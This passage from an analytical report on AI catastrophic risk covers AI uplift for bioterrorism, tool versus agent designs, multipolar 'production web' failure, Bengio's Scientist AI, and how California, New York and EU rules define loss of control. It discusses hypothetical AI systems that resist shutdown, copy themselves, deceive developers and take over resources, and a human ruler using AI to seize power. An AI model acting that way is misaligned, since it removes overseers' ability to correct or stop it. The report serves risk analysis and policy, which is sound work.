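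Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about people who already had skills, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. The trial of novices can't show how much AI would help someone like that. It is also unclear how much ignorance protects us. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, but Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, perhaps because most people who know how to carry one out don't want to.

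The risk depends heavily on the size of the uplift. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% a year. This rises to 0.14% if AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to nearly 10% if AI makes each person 100 times as likely. The trial makes a 100-fold increase look very unlikely for a novice doing a single task with a 2025 model, but it gives much less evidence about anyone else.

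### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power AI confers, whether or not people stay in control of the AI. He uses a scenario much like the printer case, in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help design, make and release a virus. The virus is meant to spread very easily, even before people feel ill, kill most of those it infects and evade known vaccines. Nielsen doesn't expect this story to convince anybody by itself. He uses it to draw out objections, and then replies to them.

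Many people first object that AI companies will train their systems to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen replies that armies, open-source developers and people who value the truth will want systems that don't refuse, and that the techniques for building a safe system also help people build an unsafe one.

Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo in reply to people who doubt that anyone wants the world to end. This Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one. But the example also shows that such a group can lack the skill to carry out its plans. Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, and according to Transformer it could have killed hundreds if the cult had not bungled the release. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

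The virus itself may be impossible. Nielsen accepts that nobody knows whether it could exist, but thinks there is a considerable chance, because nature already has viruses with each of these properties and biologists are getting better at combining them. This is his weakest reply. Some animals are as fast as a cheetah and others are as heavy as an elephant, but that gives us little reason to expect one that is both. Transformer found that experts doubted even the best virologists could make such a virus with the AI of early 2026, though some were uneasy about how uncertain they were.

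Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will respond as they have to most dangerous technologies, by controlling equipment, checking orders and investigating suspects. They will also have AI to help them. He agrees that this usually works, but fears that AI could bring change too suddenly for institutions to keep up. Experts can badly misjudge such changes. Admiral William Leahy, for example, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

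*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that any AI helps a terrorist. It argues that nobody in 2026 knows enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that people probably will within a century. If AI fits a century of research into ten years, they will know enough by 2036, even if every AI refuses every dangerous request. One reader objected that governments with fairly modest budgets may have been able to make such a pathogen for decades. Another objected that the argument assumes AI will speed up biology but not the means of managing its dangers.

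The essay argues that it doesn't matter here whether attack or defence is easier, because a risk that starts at about zero can only go up. The risk can indeed only go up, but how far it rises depends on the defences, and a rise from zero to one in a billion isn't much of a reason to do anything.

Killing everyone is also much harder than killing nearly everyone. A pandemic that killed 99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave about 80 million alive, more than the population of France. If it killed 99.99%, about 800,000 would survive. Some survivors would have natural resistance, and others would never have met an infected person. As people died or moved apart, the pathogen would have fewer chances to reach the rest.

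A pathogen's inability to steer toward an outcome makes the most practical difference for extinction, which requires every last group of survivors to die. An agent that wanted no survivors might find a way to reach people on a remote island, while a pathogen would reach them only if something happened to carry it there.

Nielsen takes little comfort in the prospect of survivors, since war and the collapse of infrastructure could kill many of them too. But to cause extinction, these would have to reach every group, including people who never relied on much infrastructure. A pandemic by itself therefore looks more likely to be a global catastrophe than the end of humanity, unless the survivors could never rebuild. Nielsen may not disagree much, since he uses "existential risk" as shorthand that includes disasters that "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Parts of his argument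 can therefore succeed even if nobody makes a pathogen that could cause extinction.

### What reduces each danger

Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one against a pathogen because, unlike a planning agent, it doesn't look for the gaps they share. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and that cleaner indoor air and a vaccine would each halve that number. Either measure alone would bring it down to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. Together they would bring it down to 0.75, and the outbreak would die out. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, calls this approach the Swiss cheese model, because each slice has holes but a stack may have none that go all the way through.

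Some layers of defense can stop a pathogen from being made. In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify that the customer has a legitimate purpose. This would help in the printer case, because even a perfect design is harmless until somebody makes it. When Transformer reported on screening in early 2026, no American law required it, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would.

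Limits on access work earlier, at the design stage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, has recommended that only verified users should have access to the riskier biological design tools. David Manheim, who runs the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, would go further and leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the data used to train language models. He suspects this would be worth doing even though it would make the models less useful to medical researchers. Manheim also thinks that most of what people should do about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Vaccines and well-funded public health agencies protect people from a pathogen whether it came from an AI, a scientist working without one, or an animal.

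For an agent that plans, the main remedies are alignment and oversight. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intended, and *oversight* means watching what it does while people can still correct it. *Alignment is not all you need* considers preventing misaligned AI much harder than preventing misuse. It expects existing measures to deal with most misuse, as they already deal with bioterrorists, but says that preventing misaligned AI may require solving fundamental problems in machine learning and philosophy. Synthesis screening would also hinder an agent that plans, but if every DNA company refused its orders, the agent could target banks instead.

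Alignment can also reduce misuse if it produces systems that reliably refuse to design weapons. But an AI that does exactly what its user wants will design the pathogen for a user who wants one. Nielsen adds that alignment work may increase the danger by making AI more attractive to customers and so speeding up its development. His example is the training from human feedback that made ChatGPT polite enough to become enormously popular. This may be a good reason to put more effort into screening and public health, but it is a less persuasive reason to do without alignment, since an agent that escaped human control could use the same dangerous biology as the cultist. Nielsen himself allows that keeping control of AI might be helpful. He rejects the idea that control is enough to make people safe, and the printer case supports him, because the AI was under its user's complete control when it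 designed the pathogen.

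## Can AI without goals of its own take the world out of human control?

The AI that designed a pathogen for a cultist pursued no goal, and the pathogen couldn't plan. Many other cases are harder to classify. A system with no goals may work for someone who has them, or give such good advice that people stop checking it. Thousands of such systems may run an economy that nobody directs. In these cases, something may still keep pushing the world towards the same outcome, and we have to identify it to judge whether the AI is powerful.

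### A person supplies the strategy

Carlsmith's APS systems have advanced capability, make plans and understand how power helps them carry out those plans. A person could supply the goals, the plans and the understanding of power to an AI that has only the capability. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Suppose instead that the AI is extremely good at mining, manufacturing and logistics but can't plan beyond its current task, and that its owner wants to rule the world. He decides which industries to take over first, tells the AI what to do when a government objects, hides its work from inspectors and runs more copies as he gets richer, until nobody else has any power.

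People have already used software in this way on a small scale. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges. The worm was sophisticated, but people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning the attack.

The owner and the AI together have all three APS properties, so one could object that this is just Carlsmith's threat divided between a person and an AI. The objection is right about the properties, but dividing them changes how the threat can be prevented. Police can arrest an owner, and courts and treaties already deal with people like him. Investigators might also intercept the instructions he has to give the AI, whereas an AI that plans for itself can keep its plans inside one computer.

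His attention also limits how many copies of the AI he can direct. If he can make 100 strategic decisions a day and each copy needs one a day, he can direct 100 copies. If each copy needs only one every 30 days, he can direct 3,000. He therefore has a strong reason to want an AI that needs less direction. The more of the strategy he hands over, the less his AI differs from one that plans for itself.

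One way to tell whether an AI or its owner is steering is to ask what would happen if the owner fell into a coma for a month. If the AI would stop at the first unexpected obstacle, the owner was steering. If it would keep finding ways past obstacles, the AI was steering and the owner had only chosen the goal. An AI that could do this against the whole world's resistance would be powerful.

The coma also bears on how bad the outcome is. One man's permanent rule over everyone else would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. But he won't live forever, and his heirs may lack his talent for strategy, so to make his rule permanent he might have to leave the AI able to enforce it without him.

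### Tools that only answer questions

An AI might also do the planning and leave the acting to people. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI, argued that this would be much safer than building an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick you into taking the first.

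Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as one line in a set of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. He thought that programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, and expected the same of AGI.

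Karnofsky also answered several objections. He argued that a tool that needs more data can report this and let people decide whether to collect it. If developers want the tool to improve itself, he said, they can stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a better tool. Another objection was that some developers might build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so they were unlikely to slow down for a theory of how to make agents friendly. He thought security measures would do more to stop them.

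*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, describes someone asking an AI tool how to prevent human suffering. One plan is to kill all humans, and another is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who sees both plans will reject the first. The difficulty comes when a plan would kill everyone but its summary leaves that out. This can happen without any deception, because a summary omits most of a long plan and the tool may not identify the part that matters to the reader.

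The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning tools into agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. Suppose a trading program and the person who checks its decisions each take half of the total time. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of trading. Once the program is 1,000 times faster, the person accounts for nearly all the remaining delay, and removing the person would make trading about 1,000 times faster. So the better the tool gets, the more its owner gains by not checking it.

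The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games.

Branwen's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to think and which experiment to run next will usually learn faster than one that has to take whatever people give it. Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

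The proof shows that agents can perform at least as well as tools, but that doesn't make them the better choice, just as being able to embezzle doesn't make a bookkeeper a better hire. Firms may prefer tools wherever a rare mistake would ruin them, and Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of such mistakes could slow the switch to agents. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect steady pressure to abandon Karnofsky's arrangement, but not to expect it to fail everywhere.

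### Danger in the plan itself

An AI tool with no power to act could still produce dangerous plans. Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that the danger can lie in the plans themselves, so it doesn't depend on anything mysterious about "agents". If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The plan could be dangerous even if nobody wrote it with bad intentions, because power helps with almost any goal and most plans that work will therefore involve getting a great deal of it.

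Unlike in the pathogen case, the request can be harmless. A hospital might ask for a way to cure every cancer within five years and receive a plan that works but also starts a process nobody can stop.

How much we should worry depends on how the AI finds its plans. A reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training an AI is not like drawing at random from all the neural networks that perform well, because training favours simple ones. A similar objection applies to plans, since an AI that has learned from human writing is likely to start with the sort of plan a person would suggest. Most human plans for curing cancer, for example, involve hiring oncologists. But if no ordinary plan can achieve the goal, the AI has to consider more unusual ones, with fewer human examples to guide it. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest for goals far beyond what people have achieved.

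A written plan can also steer events to some extent after the AI has stopped running. A simple list of steps fails when something unexpected happens, but a plan could include a response to each likely obstacle, such as another supplier to try if the first refuses. In the earlier game between an AI and humanity, a strategy was a complete plan of this kind. Someone who followed such a plan faithfully could get past a long series of obstacles without understanding why it worked.

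People can stop such a plan by no longer following it, but only until it reaches a step after which it doesn't need them, such as starting a factory that can repair and copy itself. Whether anyone can then stop the factory depends on how well it responds to obstacles, and a plan that ambitious may well have to include building an agent.

### Many systems with nobody in charge

Sound advice can also do harm when many people take it at once. Branwen mentions Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everybody's journey slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

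Engineers then build a shortcut that takes almost no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads. A navigation app directs each driver to take it, because it is always the fastest choice for that driver. Every trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than before. A driver who went back to a wide road would take 85 minutes, so the app's directions are still correct for each driver.

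*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which an economy of automated companies kills everyone. Companies use AI to assist their managers, then to replace them, because companies that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web", much like the self-sufficient economy of autonomous corporations that Critch and Krueger describe. People come to depend on the web and no longer understand it. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air.

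Critch calls what drives the web a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. He gives wars and economies as examples. If one firm slows down to protect a river, a rival takes its customers and pollutes the river anyway.

One reply to Critch is that a firm's AI could be both efficient and loyal to its shareholders. Such a firm would compete as well as any other, and its shareholders don't want to suffocate, so it isn't clear where the harm would come from. This reply works well for anything shareholders can buy for themselves. If they get richer, they can buy farmland and keep it as farmland. It works less well for air, because a shareholder who pays to clean up one firm's smoke still breathes everyone else's. The shareholders would have to act together, through a government or a treaty, while the web of firms still depended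 on them.

*Gradual disempowerment*, the title of a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is a useful name for this kind of slow loss of influence. Part of people's influence comes from being needed. A government that ignores its citizens may lose taxes, soldiers and clerks, and a company that mistreats its workers may face a strike. If machines do all of that work, people can still vote and complain, but they can't threaten to stop working. This can happen without any AI having it as a goal, as long as each employer finds machines cheaper than workers.

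The production web passes Flint's perturbation test, because if one firm fails, the others expand and total output recovers. A forest regrows in a similar way, but firms can also plan, for example by hiring lawyers, moving abroad before a new tax takes effect or designing a substitute for a banned chemical. The web can therefore get past obstacles that would stop a forest or a pathogen. Like the AI in the first disaster, it doesn't aim to kill anyone.

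### Flint's argument without agency

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint tries to justify concern about AI without assuming that it will have goals, that it will arrive quickly or that there will be only one system. He calls a system powerful if small changes to its design would have much larger effects on the future of life on the planet. Financial systems, courts and governments are powerful in this sense. (This is different from being unstoppable, since a legislature can reform a court.)

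Every powerful system so far has needed people to run it. A court couldn't deliver a summons if all its clerks and judges stayed at home. Google's search engine can answer a question without human help, but it would soon fail without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power stations. The Curiosity rover works on Mars with little help, but it influences the future only through people who study its data. AI may give us the first powerful systems that don't need people to run them. Flint thinks this possibility alone justifies paying attention.

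Flint argues that powerful systems with no human parts warrant concern as well as attention. He says people are good at improving things they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes and saucepans, but they can't tinker with human minds in the same way, so they have never been able to improve every part of a powerful system. If a system had no human parts, they could, and their own power would then grow over years or decades. Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. He argues that past gains in human power have increased existential risk, so another rapid gain probably will too, whether or not people later lose control to machines.

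Flint also argues that nobody is managing the pace. In 2021 he saw companies introducing machine learning just as fast as ordinary economic incentives would lead them to. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most profitable pace were also the wisest. The 2021 observation needs rechecking as companies and governments change their policies, and Flint acknowledges that a slower pace wouldn't by itself show that anyone had chosen it wisely.

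The historical step in Flint's argument is the weakest. Human power and existential risk have grown together over thousands of years, but this is only one case, and some kinds of power, such as the ability to deflect asteroids, make people safer. Flint agrees that power can grow without increasing risk, so his argument gives us a default expectation that more power brings more risk, but little help in predicting which uses of AI are dangerous.

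Flint's argument may also depend on steering more than it first appears to. A system that holds power for decades without human help has to replace broken parts and find new supplies when old ones run out, so it has to correct course, at least to keep itself running. Flint doesn't need to assume that AI will have human-like desires or one overriding goal, but a system that couldn't respond to obstacles wouldn't keep its power for long.

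### Scientist AI

Even if AI can be dangerous without agency, removing agency might prevent some of the worst dangers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to build Scientist AI, a system that is as intelligent as possible but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency requires affordances (means of acting), goal-directedness and intelligence. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for instance, may be highly intelligent but has no means of acting. The paper argues that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of a rogue agent, so Scientist AI is designed to have no goals and to act only by giving probabilities as answers.

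The design combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The inference machine uses all the plausible theories at once and weights each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. If one theory takes ten more bits to state than another, it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Suppose two equally weighted theories remain, and one predicts that a drug is harmless while the other gives it a 40% chance of causing liver failure. The system should report a 20% chance of liver failure, whereas a system that settled on the first theory would report that the drug is safe.

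Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and may learn to imitate those purposes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, therefore proposes labelling the training data with its sources. If the internet fills up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model becomes more likely to repeat them. Scientist AI would record who made the claim and when. It would learn more about those people, and treat the shape of the Earth as a separate question.

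The training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that the effects of a prediction can't influence how developers adjust the system. A weather forecaster who gets a bonus whenever umbrella sales rise has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, and scoring the forecaster only against old weather records would remove that reason. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and developers couldn't choose between versions by comparing their effects in the world.

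Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show mathematically that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They assume that a guardrail blocks any answer whose predicted harm is too high. To cause a disaster, the predictor would then have to underestimate harm on many related questions, in a way that fits together. Their main result is:

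chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped into bands by how far their answers are from the best possible ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

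How reassuring the inequality is depends on C and R, which nobody has measured for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster takes many coordinated errors. If it takes 20 false "safe" verdicts, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 is one in 100 billion billion. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly classed one chemical as harmless might get all 20 questions wrong. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. That rules out one way C could be large, but training might still favour some other feature that happens to be correlated with dangerous errors.

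### Would it stay that way?

A predictor can influence the world through the people who read its predictions. Suppose savers will withdraw their money from a bank if they read that it will probably fail. If the predictor announces a 5% chance of failure, they leave their money in the bank and the chance is 5%. If it announces 95%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, even though the choice greatly changes the bank's chance of failing.

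LawZero's proposal, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe it, is to train the system only to estimate how likely the failure would be *if* it announced a particular number, for many different numbers. A separate rule, which people could inspect, would then determine what to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests reporting a set of answers, so that the system doesn't have to pick one. This would correctly tell the savers that the bank's survival depends on them, but it might not reassure them.

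Bengio also suggests having the system predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The forecast then doesn't depend on the answer's own effects, but people want forecasts so that they can act on them, and this one describes a world in which nobody acts on it.

Even a predictor with no goals of its own can become part of an agent. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could write a short program that asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, would only report the answer to a user. The predictor still has no goals, but it and the program together pursue one and adjust after each result. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and they say that technical measures must be accompanied by laws and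 treaties. Their 2026 safety argument doesn't cover misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting.

Bengio has since become more willing to build the agent himself. In an interview recorded in April 2026 (Wiblin, 2026), he says that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would be as strong in practice. They also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because competing with the leading models costs so much. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI.

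Under the definition of powerful AI, the predictor and an agent that runs it in a loop should be assessed separately. The predictor alone isn't powerful, however intelligent it is, as long as it has no goals and its operators can switch it off. An agent built from it might be powerful, so a safety certification for the predictor is very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Should "steer" apply to combined systems?

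If "steer" applied only to single AI programs, the definition would miss the production web and perhaps the loop around Scientist AI. But if people could no longer stop the web, it wouldn't matter to them that no single program was in charge. So it makes sense to apply "steer" to combinations too, as Flint does when he tests whole systems and as Critch and Krueger do when they count an industry of competing programs as one AI system.

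But a government that uses computers is also a combined system, and some governments are very hard to stop. If every such combination counted as powerful AI, the term would cover much of ordinary politics. We need a way to tell whether the AI controls enough of what the system does.

Flint's test of removing the people is too strict for this purpose, because the AI in the first disaster paid people to open bank accounts and would have had trouble without any people. A more useful test is to ask which parts of the system can replace the others. If one of the AI's helpers resigns, the AI hires another. If the would-be ruler's mining software fails, he buys a new version, but if he falls into a coma, software that can't plan won't find a new ruler. In the production web, no single part replaces the others, but competition leads to the replacement of any part that is lost, including a human manager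 who quits.

| Combined system | What keeps it on course | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler and an AI that can't plan | The ruler | No, though the pair may be unstoppable to everyone else |
| A ruler and an AI that could carry on without him | The AI, towards a goal he chose | Yes, if nobody could stop it |
| A tool and people who check its advice | The people | No |
| A plan and people who follow it blindly | Responses written into the plan | Not while people could stop following it |
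| An automated production web | Competition between firms that plan | Yes, once people could no longer stop it |
| Scientist AI | Nothing, if the design works | No |
| Scientist AI in a loop that acts | The loop | Yes, if nobody could stop it |

The first row shows that it also matters who counts as "people" in "people could not stop it". The ruler could stop his AI whenever he liked, just as a government could stop an AI that always obeyed it, but that doesn't help the rest of humanity. When a combined system includes people, it is better to ask whether the people outside it could stop it. They may be unable to stop the ruler and his AI, and the pair would then be powerful even though the AI alone was not.

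The definition doesn't cover the years in which people could still stop the web but don't, and Kokotajlo's point of no return may fall within those years. Each time a manager replaces a department with software, people become slightly less able to stop the web, but for almost all of that time the systems involved don't count as powerful.

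## How do laws and company safety rules draw the line?

Rule-makers have to act while people still control AI systems, because a law that applied only to systems nobody could stop would be hard to enforce. California, New York and the European Union all first pick out the largest models, mainly by how much computing went into training them, and then list the dangers that developers have to consider. All three treat help with weapons and escape from human control as separate dangers.

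### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA database, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers of such models must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

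A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if it is foreseeable and material, and if a frontier model would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to be doing at least one of three things:

- (A) giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
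- (B) carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- (C) evading the control of its developer or user.

Item C comes closest to "people could not stop it", but it requires much less. A model that evaded its developer for one afternoon could meet it, even if the police shut down every copy by evening. The harm threshold is also far below a global catastrophe.

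New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Under both laws, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Without that rule, a minor escape could pass the $1 billion mark if news of it led investors to sell.

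### Two disasters under SB 53

The two disasters at the start of this report are a good test of these items. Suppose one large developer trained both AI systems with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each.

Item A covers the system that designed the pathogen, because it gave expert-level help with a biological weapon and the release killed far more than 50 people. Item C doesn't apply, because the system did what its user asked. Item B probably doesn't apply either, because a person requested the design, read it and decided what to do with it.

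The same disaster could still fall outside SB 53. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a design copied from a published paper might be exempt. It also covers only models with broad training data and a wide range of uses, so it might not cover a specialised biology program, however dangerous the program's designs.

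Item C covers the system that set out to expand its computing capacity once its copies keep running after the engineers try to shut it down. Item B covers some of what it does next, because breaking into a server is a cyberattack and tricking someone out of money is theft by false pretence. But the list doesn't include paying people to open bank accounts or buying up farmland.

The words "single incident" may cause more difficulty, because they suit a sudden disaster better than a slow one. People die over months or years as the system takes land, water and electricity. A court could treat the escape as one incident that led to all the deaths, or each diversion of water as a separate incident.

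The would-be ruler described earlier, who directs an AI that can't plan for itself, is even harder to cover. His AI never evades his control, and he supervises everything it does, so none of the three items clearly applies unless the AI helps him make one of the listed weapons. Other laws would apply for as long as someone could enforce them against him.

When an item applies, SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk, publish a summary and explain how they manage it, but it doesn't ban the model. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" that is much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

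Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes but hurts nobody, they have to report it only if the model used deception to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the EU's code of practice for AI developers treats a model copying itself out of secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

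The reporting deadlines differ too. California allows 15 days after discovery, the EU code allows five, and New York allows three. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose, as before, that an escaped system doubles its number of copies every day and people can shut down at most 1,000. If the developer notices the first copy and waits until the deadline to report it, there will be 8 copies under New York's deadline, 32 under the EU code's and 32,768 under California's 15-day deadline.

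### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test, in *Article 51*, is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A model trained this way would be over the European threshold but under the Californian one. With three times as many chips, it would be just over the Californian threshold too.

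Providers can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They may have good reason to, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) quotes the definition as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The best model would therefore qualify even if all models were weak. If the most advanced models became unstoppable, a model slightly behind them might be unstoppable too, but its provider could argue that it didn't match them.

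The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter want the rules to stay focused on the most advanced models. Their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and ask the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than computing. Their worry about burdening providers of ordinary models is reasonable, but a rule that covers only the most advanced models could miss less advanced ones that are still dangerous.

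The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. Every signatory has to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Recital 110* of the Act similarly lists separate concerns, including intentional misuse, unintended problems of control, weapons, hacking and self-replication. It also mentions chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", which would be a serious disaster but a much smaller one than powerful AI could cause.

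The code also divides the sources of risk much as this report divides power, into what a model can do, what it tends to do and what affordances it has, such as tools, computing power or physical systems. The same model could therefore need a new assessment when its developer connects it to a power grid. The code says that harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse can contribute to systemic risk, but it doesn't require such harm for a risk to be systemic.

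### What counts as loss of control?

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, defines it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no ready way for people to regain it. Of the official definitions, this is closest to the second clause of the definition of powerful AI, although it describes something that has happened, while the clause describes something a system could cause.

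Suppose a developer can't shut down a model for a week, and then a national agency does it in an hour. The code's definition probably applies, because the developer couldn't reliably shut the model down that week. The stricter definition probably doesn't, because somebody had a way to regain control all along. It also excludes a stolen model that obeys the thief perfectly, because the thief controls it. The code's definition is about "a model", so it fits poorly with the automated production web, in which each firm can switch off its own AI but nobody can stop the whole economy.

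SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, complains in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also finds that neither California nor the EU has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight. For AI that works inside a company, the paper proposes asking whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes the AI makes. Including "audit" is sensible because, as Wiener pointed out, people can't stop what they don't know about.

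### The companies' own thresholds

SB 53 leaves each large developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer can change them later, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Even so, the stricter a company's own rules are, the easier it is to penalise.

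The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability. A model reaches *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI applies the levels separately to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

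This comes close to the steering clause, since a model that attacks a well-defended target has to get past people who are trying to keep it out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model to customers that month, so Critical presumably does not mean that nobody could stop the model.

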